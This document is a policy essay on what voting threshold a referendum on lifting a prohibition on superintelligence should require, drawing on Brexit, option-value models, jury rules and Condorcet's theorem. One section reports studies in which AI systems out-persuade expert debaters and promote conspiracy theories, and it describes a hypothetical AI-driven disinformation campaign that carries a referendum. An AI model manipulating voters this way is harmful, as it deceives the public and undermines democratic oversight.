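On 23 June 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, under a simple-majority rule with no quorum. Leave won by 17,410,742 votes to 16,141,241, according to the BBC's *UK votes to LEAVE the EU*. Leave's total was 51.9% of the valid votes and 37.4% of the electorate. If Remain had won by the same margin, Britain could have voted again a few years later. Leaving is much harder to undo. Britain could rejoin only with the consent of every member state, and they wouldn't have to restore its old exemptions, such as the one from adopting the euro.

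As with Brexit, approval in a vote on superintelligence would be harder to reverse than rejection, but the difference would be more extreme. Economists have modeled choices like this, and some of their models yield a percentage for the approval threshold.

### Unfinished business

In May 2016 Nigel Farage, the leader of the anti-EU party UKIP, said that a 52–48 win for Remain "would be unfinished business by a long way", but that a two-thirds majority for Remain would end the matter. Prime Minister David Cameron, who backed Remain, answered that Britain had "referendums not Neverendums" (both quoted in the BBC's *Nigel Farage*). Five weeks later Leave won 52–48, and Farage declared victory.

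His remark described the two options accurately, though it sounds like special pleading. A narrow win for Remain would have left the question open.

Another Leave supporter, William Oliver Healey, had the same worry. In a post quoted by the blog Science 2.0, he explains that he started a petition when Leave looked unlikely to win. It called for a second referendum if the winning side got less than 60% on a turnout below 75%. The result met both conditions, with turnout at 72.2%, and the petition became popular with Remain supporters, ending with 4,150,262 signatures. According to the UK Parliament's *EU Referendum Rules triggering a 2nd EU Referendum*, the government replied that the law had set no threshold, and a committee of MPs added that it was too late to change the rules.

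Ten years after the referendum, 57% of Britons think the country was wrong to leave and 55% want to rejoin, though not if Britain loses its old exemptions (YouGov's *What do Britons think of Brexit, 10 years since the referendum?*). Most would favour a new referendum, but politicians have little interest in holding one (CBS News' *10 years after "Brexit" vote, majority of Britons say leaving European Union* (2026)). Voters of every party say that a government that decided to rejoin should hold a referendum first (YouGov's *If the government decides to rejoin EU, Britons say there should be*). These polls show that a majority can want to reverse a decision for years without getting the chance, though they don't prove that the 2016 result misrepresented voters at the time.

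### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, modelled a country that repeatedly chooses between staying and leaving. Once it leaves, it can never return.

Staying gives everyone a payoff of 1/2 in each period, while leaving gives each person either 1 or 0. The share who would gain from leaving, *p*, changes at random from one period to the next because events such as a recession or a refugee crisis affect who benefits. People also care less about the future than the present, so a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth only δ today, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. A patient society has a δ close to 1.

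If leaving were reversible, the best policy would be to leave whenever more than half the population gains and to return whenever less than half does. When leaving is permanent, a planner who wants the highest average payoff should leave only if *p* reaches a higher cutoff,

*p*\* = 1/2 + Δ\*.

The extra term, Δ\*, is the option value of staying. It solves the equation

Δ\* = δE[max(0, Δ\* + 1/2 − *p*)],

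where E means the average over all the values that *p* might take in the next period. If *p* turns out to be high, the country will leave then, and having waited brings no further advantage, which accounts for the zero. If *p* turns out to be low, the country is glad that it stayed. It is better off by 1/2 − *p* than if it had left, and it still has the option.

The equation is easy to solve if *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average then works out at *p*\*²/2, so *p*\* − 1/2 = δ*p*\*²/2, and the solution is

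*p*\* = 1/(1 + √(1 − δ)).

| Discount factor δ | Share who must gain before leaving is best | Average number of periods until that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 76% | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 91% | 11 |

Suppose δ is 0.9 and 60% of people would gain from leaving now. Leaving raises the average payoff this period by 0.1 but gives up an option worth 0.26, so the country should wait. In this version of the model, people vote according to their gain in the current period, so the planner can get the best policy by requiring 76% of the vote.

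The cutoff also depends on how long a period lasts, meaning how often opinion has a real chance to change. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the formula gives 85% if *p* changes every year but only 66% if it changes every ten years. A two-thirds rule would suit a fairly patient society in which opinion shifts about once a decade. Nobody knows how quickly opinion on superintelligence would shift, so the formula can't give a threshold for a treaty. But under the formula, ordinary assumptions can lead to thresholds well above two-thirds, even if they include no risk of catastrophe.

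Sometimes the best policy is never to leave, even if everyone would gain today. This happens when fewer than half the people gain on average and

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − average *p*)).

In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's examples, 43% gain on average, so the condition holds if δ is at least 0.875. Take δ = 0.9. In a period when everyone gains, leaving adds 0.5 to the average payoff. In each later period, it lowers the payoff by 0.07 on average. Discounted to the present, those later losses total 0.64, which is more than the initial gain.

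### Voters who expect others to be in a hurry

In the 43% example, everyone, including the people who would gain from leaving today, agrees that the country would do best never to leave. But a simple-majority vote can still lead it to leave within a few periods.

A voter who would gain 0.5 from leaving now will vote to stay if she expects others to keep voting to stay, because staying is then worth 0.64 to her in the future. If she instead expects everyone to vote for their own immediate gain, staying is worth only 0.31. The chance that more than half would gain is about 40% in each period, so the country will probably leave soon whatever happens today, and she votes to leave while she can benefit. If enough people share either expectation, their votes make it true.

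A high enough threshold removes the bad outcome, because it postpones the expected departure and so makes staying more valuable. In this example, the threshold has to be above 78%. A lower supermajority, such as 60%, slows a hasty departure but doesn't rule it out.

Something similar could happen in a vote on superintelligence. People often argue that someone will build it anyway, so their own country might as well have the benefits early. A voter who would prefer a lasting prohibition could accept that argument and vote yes.

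In the model, setting the threshold too low can do more harm than setting it too high. If it is too low and leaving is a bad idea in the long run, the loss grows without limit as δ approaches 1. If it is too high and leaving is a good idea in the long run, the loss stays below 1, the most that one person can receive in a single period. The second loss is small because people who would lose from leaving today but expect to gain later start voting for it to avoid waiting. This part of the result doesn't carry over well to superintelligence, because people who think it would kill them won't vote for it to save time. An excessive threshold could therefore block a beneficial system for much longer than the model implies.

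Farage's remark suggested another rule to Moldovanu and Rosar, under which either side wins permanently if it reaches a set margin and any closer result leads to a new vote in the next period. Healey's petition proposed a similar rule. A sufficiently patient society that should never leave will not leave under this rule, whatever margin is set (in the 43% example, δ has to be above 0.92). Voters know that staying will eventually win by enough to become permanent, which makes staying today more attractive. The rule also treats the two options equally, so both sides might accept it more readily.

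For superintelligence, though, one of the two permanent results would have to be a prohibition that nobody could ever lift, and FLI doesn't ask for that in its statement.

The case for a supermajority also depends on how divided people are. In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's examples, simple majority is the best rule when only 20% of the population has extreme gains or losses and the rest are mostly near the middle. When at least half are at the extremes, a supermajority is generally better. Simple majority is also best if the same people are certain to gain in every period, because voters then learn nothing by waiting.

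### When the chance to wait does harm

*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) reached a narrower range of percentages with a simpler model. A group can approve an irreversible project now or vote on it once more later. In each of the two periods, every person has a 50% chance of getting a benefit of 1 from the project, independent of the other period and of other people. The cost is the same for everyone and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. People know whether they would benefit now but not whether they would benefit later. The threshold is the same in both votes.

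The best threshold is then between 7/11 (63.6%) and two-thirds. It is close to Caplin and Nalebuff's 64% only by coincidence. Simple majority would be best if the group had to decide once and for all in the first period, but it is the worst rule when the group can wait, worse even than unanimity.

Suppose the project costs everyone 0.8 per period and the group is large. With only one vote, even the people who benefit today would reject it, because they expect to receive 1.5 over the two periods and pay 1.6. Now add a second vote under simple majority. A rejected project has an even chance of passing next time, when the average person would lose 0.3, so rejecting it today carries an expected loss of about 0.15. For today's beneficiaries, approving it today carries an expected loss of only 0.1. They therefore vote for a project they expect to lose from, to get the benefit before other people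 impose the cost on them.

The opposite happens with good projects. People who don't benefit today vote no because they hope to benefit if the project passes later. A higher threshold weakens both motives.

In groups of more than five, the option to wait can do more harm than good even under the best threshold, in which case the group would do better with a single, final simple-majority vote. Unlike an individual, a group can lose by having this option because its members use it against each other.

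The harm disappears if the threshold can be low in the first vote and high in the second. This would mean raising the threshold each time a proposal comes back. Messner and Polborn doubt that this would work in practice, because nobody could determine objectively whether a proposal was new or an old one under another name. A law on superintelligence might avoid this problem if every vote concerned the same prohibition.

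Supermajority percentages matter much less in a national referendum than they seem to. If millions of people each have an independent, even chance of benefiting, almost exactly 50% will benefit every time, so thresholds of 55% and 67% would block the same disputed projects. The difference between thresholds matters mainly in small bodies, such as a council of states.

The result also doesn't depend entirely on irreversibility. If the group might be able to cancel the project later, and cancelling takes the same supermajority, the best threshold rises slightly instead of falling. In this model, a supermajority rule mostly serves to select projects whose winners gain more than the losers lose.

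*Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012) identifies a further danger for small bodies. In its model, a committee watches evidence arrive and can stop whenever enough members vote for one of two options. Under majority rule, a single extremely impatient member can make the whole committee decide almost at once. The others fear that this member will settle on the wrong option as soon as the evidence leans that way, so they rush to vote for their own favourite first. A supermajority rule prevents this, but the committee then tends to deliberate for too long, although one very patient member can't hold everyone up unless the rule is unanimity. An executive council deciding on superintelligence might well include one government in a great hurry.

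### Repeated and successive votes

An irreversible yes needs to happen only once, so repeated votes make an accidental yes more likely. If each vote on lifting a prohibition has a 10% chance of passing by accident, perhaps because of a scandal on the other side or unusually low turnout, seven votes give a 52% chance of at least one yes.

A waiting period after each no vote slows down repeated voting. The law that allows votes on Irish unity in Northern Ireland requires at least seven years between them, so a seventh vote would come at least 42 years after the first, compared with six years if votes were annual. But the waiting period doesn't make any single vote more reliable.

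Requiring two yes votes in a row does. The table gives the chance that a proposal succeeds at some point in seven votes, assuming the votes are independent.

| Chance of a yes in each vote | If one yes is enough | If two in a row are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 5% |
| 50% | 99% | 73% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Requiring a second yes vote protects well against accidental approval and does little to a popular proposal except delay it. It offers much less protection against a proposal that splits the public evenly. To stop one of those, a rule would have to require a supermajority in each vote or strictly limit the number of attempts.

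The votes also have to be far enough apart to be roughly independent. If a popular leader or a technology boom produced the first yes, a second vote six months later would probably have the same result.

Four days after the Brexit vote, Rogoff (2016) proposed a rule of this kind in *Britain's democratic failure*. Rogoff, a Harvard economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, called the procedure Britain had used "Russian roulette for republics". He suggested two popular votes at least two years apart, followed by a 60% vote in the House of Commons. Several leading political scientists had told him there was no accepted standard for such decisions. Eight years after the referendum, in Project Syndicate's *Britain's Democratic Failure*, he still favoured a supermajority and argued that radical change needs a mandate that can survive the normal swings between elections.

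Requiring a majority large enough to survive the usual swing in support between elections is a better test than any fixed percentage, because it accounts for how stable support is. In a country where the parties' support usually moves by five points between elections, a 52% vote fails the test and a 60% vote probably passes.

Rogoff assumed that parliament would have no say, but in January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed an act of parliament to begin leaving the EU. MPs backed the bill by 498 to 114, well above the 60% he proposed, although most of them had campaigned to remain. A vote by legislators is a weak check once the public has voted.

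To amend Sweden's constitution, parliament has to pass the same text twice, with a general election in between. A simple majority is enough each time. The proposal must normally be introduced at least nine months before the election. A third of the members can also force a referendum, held on election day, that can reject the amendment but not approve it. In 2023 a Swedish commission recommended requiring a two-thirds majority in the second vote, because a narrow majority could otherwise rewrite the constitution quite quickly.

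The Swedish method gives voters time to learn what their representatives have done and replace them. But elections cover many issues, and the electoral system can distort the result. Britain held two general elections between the referendum and its departure on 31 January 2020. In the second, in December 2019, the Conservatives won a large majority of seats on a promise to complete Brexit, while just over half the votes went to parties that wanted another referendum. For superintelligence, two referendums would give a clearer result than one referendum and an election.

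### How well the models fit superintelligence

In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, the country always survives, and the lowest payoff anyone can get is 0 in each period. A small risk of catastrophe changes their result. Suppose *p* is again equally likely to take any value, δ is 0.99, and leaving carries some risk of a catastrophe after which all payoffs are zero. Never leaving is worth 50 in total, and leaving in a period when everyone gains is worth 50.5 if it goes well. A 1% chance of catastrophe lowers the expected value of leaving to just under 50, so the country should never leave, however large the majority.

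However, the model limits gains as well as losses. If success meant that everyone received 1 in every period forever, it would be worth 100, and the planner would prefer a 40% chance of extinction to never leaving. Most people would find that unacceptable, and with reason, but it shows how much the answer depends on the value of success. People who disagree about superintelligence often disagree about that value.

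The country in the model also has no rivals, so it can keep the option for as long as it likes. If there is instead a chance *h* in each period that another country takes the irreversible step first, with the same consequences for everyone, δ(1 − *h*) replaces δ in the formula. This lowers the cutoff exactly as greater impatience would. With δ at 0.99, the cutoff falls from 91% to 75% if *h* is 10%, and to 58% if *h* is 50%.

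In the model, a high threshold in one country makes sense only if other countries are also held back, and it makes less sense the sooner they are likely to build superintelligence. The threshold never falls below half in this version of the model, because a race gives a country no reason to build something that most of its people expect to lose from, unless coming second is worse than coming first.

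If a prohibition becomes easier to evade over time, as the one in MIRI's draft treaty might, *h* rises without anybody voting for it.

Finally, waiting has to teach people something. In both models, people learn over time who gains and who loses. Moldovanu and Rosar mention earlier work by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, who found that voters are too attached to the status quo when they can learn about a reform only by trying it. Some AI researchers similarly argue that nobody can learn to control powerful systems without building them. But Fernandez and Rodrik's result requires a reform that people can repeal if it goes badly. If the first superintelligence cannot be withdrawn, researchers will have to learn from weaker systems, and a prohibition could allow that.

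### Whether delay is irreversible too

Supporters of superintelligence object that a prohibition is irreversible too, at least for some of the roughly 60 million people who die each year. They conclude that neither option should require a higher threshold.

The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In each period of waiting, Moldovanu and Rosar's planner also permanently loses the payoff that people would have had if the country had left. The calculation includes that loss, and the cutoff is still above one half. Option value depends on whether a choice closes off later choices. A year of prohibition causes deaths, but voters can still approve superintelligence afterwards, whereas a disastrous approval may leave them with no later choice to make.

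About sixty million people die each year, which is about 0.7% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, each year of delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to save more lives than it lost, counting only people alive now. In practice a smaller reduction would be enough, because superintelligence wouldn't save everyone at once, and because a prohibition would still allow specialised AI for medicine, which could prevent some of the same deaths.

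Suppose building superintelligence today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and ten years of research would halve that risk. Success would raise everyone's payoff in each period from 1/2 to 1. With a discount rate of about 1% a year, waiting is slightly better, with a total discounted payoff of 90.7 against 90 for building now. With a rate of 3%, building now is better, even if the ten years of research would remove the risk completely. So two people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about a ten-year halt if one cares less about the distant future.

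Voters might also disagree about whose future counts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that if everyone who might ever live counts equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. But only people alive today can vote in a referendum, and a patient with two years to live could reasonably vote to accept a risk that would be indefensible to take on their grandchildren's behalf.

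The argument about losing a lead is stronger in one respect, because a lost lead can close off later choices. If a hostile government builds superintelligence first and can control it, a country that waited may never get to decide anything again. The argument does not hold if nobody can control the system, because disaster then follows whichever country builds it first. Approval could also speed up the race, since a rival that sees one country lift its prohibition has less reason to keep its own. The chance of being overtaken therefore depends partly on the country's own vote, which the simple formula omits by keeping *h* fixed.

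## Jury unanimity and the cost of a wrong approval

Most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, so an American jury must be unanimous to convict. People who fear superintelligence reason similarly, because a wrong approval may be impossible to reverse. Whether unequal errors call for a high threshold depends on why voters make mistakes, though the jury example seems to support one.

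### Twelve votes out of twelve

In 2016 a Louisiana jury convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by ten votes to two, and the judge sentenced him to life without parole. In any other state except Oregon, the two dissenters would have prevented the conviction. In April 2020 the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three, holding that the constitutional right to a jury trial requires a unanimous verdict to convict anyone of a serious offence, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ramos v. Louisiana*. The ruling overturned a 1972 decision, according to ABA Journal's *In Gorsuch opinion, Supreme Court rules unanimous verdict is needed to convict*.

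The court traced unanimity to 14th-century England. Louisiana had abandoned it in 1898, at a convention that set out to secure white supremacy, so that white jurors could outvote the one or two black members of a jury.

In most states an acquittal also has to be unanimous. If the jurors can't agree, the judge declares a mistrial and the prosecutors may try again. Oregon still lets ten jurors acquit, although it now takes twelve to convict, so its rule favours acquittal.

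The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* describes this maxim as a natural reason to require more votes for a conviction. Taken literally, the maxim means a juror should vote to convict only if the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. This threshold applies to each juror's own vote and doesn't determine how many votes a conviction should require.

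### Condorcet's theorem with unequal costs

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how likely a majority vote is to be right. Suppose a question has a right answer, such as whether a particular superintelligent system would be safe, and each voter independently finds it with probability *r*. If *r* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If *r* is 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101. In a group of 10,001, the majority is right about 98% of the time if *r* is 0.51 and wrong about 98% of the time if *r* is 0.49.

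The theorem treats both errors alike, but it is easy to extend. Each yes vote multiplies the odds that yes is the right answer by *r*/(1 − *r*), and each no vote divides them by the same number. Opposing votes cancel out, so only the lead matters. A lead of *m* votes multiplies the odds by

(*r*/(1 − *r*))*ᵐ*.

If a wrong approval is *C* times as bad as a wrong rejection, approval is justified once the odds that it is right exceed *C* to 1. The table shows the lead in votes needed to exceed those odds, assuming both answers are equally likely to be right before the vote.

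| How much worse a wrong yes is | Lead needed, *r* = 0.51 | Lead needed, *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 58 votes | 6 votes |
| 1,000 times | 173 votes | 18 votes |
| 1 million times | 346 votes | 35 votes |
| 1 trillion times | 691 votes | 69 votes |

With ten million ballots, a lead of 173 is a yes share of 50.0009%. Making the stakes a thousand times higher adds only another 173 votes to the required lead, because each vote multiplies the odds. A sceptic who initially thought the system was a thousand times more likely to be dangerous than safe would also need just 173 more. High stakes alone therefore come nowhere near justifying a two-thirds rule in a national referendum.

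The same formula also gives absurd results. In Austria's 1978 referendum, the no side won by 30,068 votes. If each voter had independently had a 0.51 probability of being right, that lead would have made the odds that the reactor should stay closed about 10⁵²² to 1. No referendum can justify that much certainty. Like Penrose's square-root law, the formula is wrong because it depends on the assumption that voters decide independently.

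### When voters are wrong together

Suppose 1,000 people vote on approving a system that is unsafe. Each would independently judge correctly with probability 0.6, so about 600 would vote no and 400 yes, and the chance of a yes majority would be less than one in a billion. Then the company that built the system publishes a falsified safety test, and 30% of the people who were going to vote no believe it. That moves about 180 votes, and the proposal passes by about 580 to 420. Adding more voters doesn't help, because the test misleads the same share of the new people who would have voted no.

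An official couldn't detect the fraud from the vote count, because the same 1,000 people would have cast about 600 yes votes for a safe system without any deception. A 60% threshold would stop the fraudulent proposal but also about half of the safe ones, and a two-thirds threshold would stop nearly all of both. A high threshold is most useful when a safe system would win more support than deception could win for an unsafe one.

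A slightly more general model shows when two-thirds is about right. Suppose that, without any shared errors, a safe system would get 55% of the vote and an unsafe one 45%. Shared errors then push the whole electorate up or down by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* percentage points. If the electorate is large enough for individual errors to average out, the yes share that justifies approval is

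50 + *s*² × ln *C* / 10,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The 10 is the gap between 55 and 45.

| Typical shared swing (*s*) | Wrong yes 10 times worse | 1,000 times worse | 1 million times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50.2% | 50.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 points | 50.9% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| 5 points | 55.8% | 67.3% | 84.5% |
| 10 points | 73.0% | Impossible | Impossible |

If swings are five points and a wrong yes is a thousand times worse than a wrong no, the threshold is almost exactly two-thirds. This is a better argument for a two-thirds rule than the stakes alone, though other reasonable inputs give 53% or 85%. The size of the swing matters more than the stakes because the formula squares it. "Impossible" in the table means that even a unanimous yes would be too weak as evidence.

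The bell curve probably makes the table too optimistic, since it treats very large swings as extremely rare. Suppose that one unsafe system in 20 came with a deception powerful enough to win a vote under any rule. A yes vote, however large, could then multiply the odds that a system is safe by at most 20. Someone who wanted odds of 1,000 to 1 could not get them from a referendum and would have to rely mainly on tests of the system itself.

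### How much AI persuasion a margin could absorb

AI could become the source of such a shared error, and the companies that want approval would own some of the most persuasive systems. The strongest evidence of this persuasiveness comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In its first experiment, people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and been paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

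Coaching the debaters to face the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. Their disadvantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, in replies of about 50 words instead of nearly 300. AI therefore seems to win by giving more information faster, which is worrying only if the information is misleading.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system told to argue either for or against it. The system substantially shifted beliefs in both directions. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

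Persuasion is harder outside such studies. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for a single, openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because nobody can force people to have such conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the large effects in studies have carried over to real politics.

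These figures roughly show how much persuasion each threshold could withstand, assuming the public is evenly split and only the yes side uses AI. The last column gives the share of voters who would need to have one open conversation to carry the proposal over the threshold, if each conversation shifts support by 21 points.

| Threshold | Swing needed from an even split | Voters who would need a conversation |
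|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 points | 24% |
| 60% | 10 points | 48% |
| Two-thirds | 16.7 points | 79% |
| Three-quarters | 25 points | More than everyone |

Stealth persuasion alone would barely matter, since even a 55% rule can absorb more than a one-point shift. A two-thirds rule also looks fairly safe, because it is hard to imagine four in five voters listening to an argument for superintelligence. But a referendum is unusual because voters might well ask a chatbot what the question means. Landemore's plan to consult hundreds of millions of people through the AI companies' own chatbots would deliberately create conversations on that scale.

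Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 48% of people who opposed a policy before talking to AI supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% of opponents who talked to humans. Suppose 40% of a country favours ending the prohibition and 60% opposes it. If everyone had one such conversation with AI and no supporter changed sides, support would rise to 69%, enough to pass a two-thirds rule. This is close to a worst case, because participants gave their new ratings straight after the conversation, and in a real campaign opponents would also use AI to respond. It still shows that a supermajority rule gives little protection once most voters are misled.

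David Altman, a political scientist at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, imagines a referendum of this kind in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026). In a European country in 2029, an AI system drafts an initiative for mass deportations and organises the signature collection. The initiative's backers flood online forums with posts from invented mothers and retired soldiers, and a faked recording of a political leader circulates before anyone can debunk it. The measure passes with 58% of the vote.

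A 60% rule would have stopped it, but Altman made up the 58% figure and could as easily have written 68%. He also mentions a real vote that would have passed under every threshold discussed so far. In November 2024, 90.6% of voters in Qatar agreed to abolish elections to its legislative council, a few weeks after the emir announced the vote. Large majorities are sometimes a sign that voters heard only one side.

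Altman proposes labels on AI-generated political material, penalties for fake grassroots campaigns, and a compulsory period for public debate after an initiative qualifies for the ballot and before the vote. He doesn't propose a higher threshold. The experiments by Costello and colleagues support the debate period, since corrections worked when people received them. A delay would help less against a system that kept producing new falsehoods, or against an error that the experts shared.

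### Why unanimity can convict the innocent

A very high threshold can also change how people vote. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models a jury whose members vote strategically. Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the outcome only if the other 11 all vote guilty. If those 11 are voting on the evidence they saw, the defendant is almost certainly guilty, so a juror with doubts has a reason to vote guilty anyway. But the others can reason the same way, and then their guilty votes are much weaker evidence of guilt than they seem.

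Suppose each of 12 jurors privately receives evidence that points to the correct verdict 80% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, and the jurors accept Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio. Under a unanimity rule, the model has a stable outcome in which jurors whose evidence points to innocence still vote guilty 57% of the time.

| Votes needed to convict | How jurors vote | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
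|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | On their own evidence | 0.4% | 2% |
| 12 of 12 | On their own evidence | 4 in a billion | 93% |
| 12 of 12 | Strategically | 0.6% | 66% |

A unanimity rule almost never convicts an innocent defendant if jurors simply vote on their own evidence, but if they vote strategically, it convicts more innocent defendants and acquits more guilty ones than a bare majority rule would. Adding jurors makes this worse, raising the chance of convicting an innocent defendant towards 0.7%. Under any fixed threshold short of unanimity, both errors shrink towards zero as the jury grows. In this model, strategic voters in a large electorate would reach the right answer about as reliably under a two-thirds rule as under a simple majority.

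Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that the model left out two features of real juries. Jurors can pool their evidence by talking before they vote. And a divided jury usually leads to a mistrial, so one juror's vote is also decisive when the other 11 want to acquit. A juror can then no longer infer from having a decisive vote that the defendant is guilty. With either feature added, honest voting can be stable, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

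*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in a laboratory. Groups of three or six people had to decide which of two jars was in front of them. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held the reverse. Each person privately drew one ball and then voted. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others needed unanimity, and in some rounds they held a straw poll first.

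Without a straw poll, many people voted against their own evidence under unanimity. Those whose ball pointed to innocence voted guilty 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six, where the theory predicts 31% and 65%. The theory also predicts that a group of six will convict 19% of innocent defendants under unanimity, compared with 7% if everyone votes honestly and four votes are enough to convict. But the experimental juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain this by adding random mistakes to the model, since a single mistaken vote for innocence blocks a unanimous conviction.

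Few voters in a national referendum would consider what they could infer from their own vote being decisive. A council of governments that had to reach consensus would be more like a jury. A minister who doubted a system's safety might reason that the other governments had better laboratories and would not all have agreed if it were dangerous. If every minister reasoned this way, the council could approve a system that all of them privately doubted. Discussion would help only if the governments shared their evidence honestly, and rivals in a race to build superintelligence have reasons to withhold or misrepresent theirs.

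### Two cost curves

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered a general way to choose a threshold. They imagined someone who must pick a voting rule before knowing which side of future votes they will be on. Raising the required share reduces the harm that other people's decisions may do to this person, and at unanimity that harm is zero because nobody can do anything to them without their consent. But raising it also increases the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, most steeply near unanimity, when the last few people can demand large concessions for their votes. The best rule minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the burden of reaching agreement. Simple majority has no special status in this scheme, and the best threshold depends on the kind of decision.

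Buchanan and Tullock drew the curves without numbers. As a simple example, let *k* be the required share, and suppose that the harm is *H* × (1 − *k*) and the effort of reaching agreement is *D*/(1 − *k*), where *H* and *D* set the heights of the two curves. The total is then smallest when 1 − *k* equals √(*D*/*H*).

| *H* divided by *D* | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 9 | Two-thirds |
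| 100 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

Different curves would give different percentages, but for any curves of this general shape, greater harm pushes the threshold towards unanimity. Malyshev (2019), in *Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which people vote purely on whether a proposal benefits them. If the average winner gains *G* and the average loser loses *L*, a proposal does more good than harm when the share of winners is above

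*L*/(*L* + *G*).

In Malyshev's model, the required majority is two-thirds if losers lose twice as much as winners gain, and 99.9% if they lose a thousand times as much. In the extension of Condorcet's theorem, a wrong yes that was a thousand times worse than a wrong no required a lead of only 173 votes. Condorcet's voters all want the same outcome and disagree about a fact, so each no vote is weak evidence that a yes would be a mistake. In Malyshev's model, each no vote comes from someone the proposal would harm, which is why the results differ so much.

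A vote on superintelligence would mix reports of personal loss with judgements about a shared danger. A translator who votes no to keep her job is reporting a personal loss, which Malyshev's formula counts correctly. Someone who votes no for fear of extinction is judging a danger that yes voters would also face if it proved real. Extinction doesn't divide people into winners and losers, so it gives no reason to set the threshold at 99.9%.

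Buchanan and Tullock's first curve also doesn't hold for superintelligence. They assume that a unanimous decision harms no one, because people don't consent to things that hurt them. But if everyone mistakenly believes that a system is safe, a unanimous vote to build it kills everyone. Unanimity among voters also doesn't protect people who cannot vote, such as children and, in a national referendum, foreigners. Buchanan and Tullock expect winners to compensate losers in return for their votes, but no payment can compensate someone for being killed.

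Even without these problems, a threshold set strictly by the curves would amount to a permanent ban. If the possible harm is the death of everyone, almost any chance of it pushes the best threshold close to 100%, and no electorate of millions has ever agreed on anything that completely. The height of the harm curve also depends on how likely extinction is, so the way to make a lower threshold defensible is to reduce that likelihood. That is the role of the other condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, scientific consensus that the system is safe. If scientists had established that before the vote, the remaining harms would be mostly losses of jobs, money and power. Those harms do divide people into winners and losers, and Buchanan and Tullock's method can handle them.

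## The rules compared on the same votes and polls

The simplest way to find out how often the rules would produce different results is to apply them all to the same votes. The arguments for one threshold over another give little indication of this.

### Three results from one public

Suppose a country with 1,000 eligible voters holds a referendum on lifting a prohibition on superintelligence. Turnout is 60%, and 58% of those who vote say yes, so yes wins by 348 votes to 252, with the support of 34.8% of the electorate. The table adds two other results, one with a bigger lead on a lower turnout and one with a smaller lead on a higher turnout.

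| Rule | 58% yes, 60% turnout (348 to 252) | 70% yes, 45% turnout (315 to 135) | 52% yes, 85% turnout (442 to 408) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 55% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 60% | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Two-thirds | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 50% turnout quorum | Passes, unless 40% of opponents stay at home | Fails | Passes, unless 86% of opponents stay at home |
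| 25% approval quorum | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 40% approval quorum | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 25% rejection quorum | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Double majority | Depends on the regions | Almost certainly passes | Depends on the regions |
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails | Fails |

At 60% turnout, two-thirds of the vote and 40% of the electorate both equal 400 votes, so the 58% result falls 52 votes short of both. At other turnouts, the two rules can produce opposite outcomes. The 70% result satisfies only the two-thirds rule, and the 52% result satisfies only the approval quorum.

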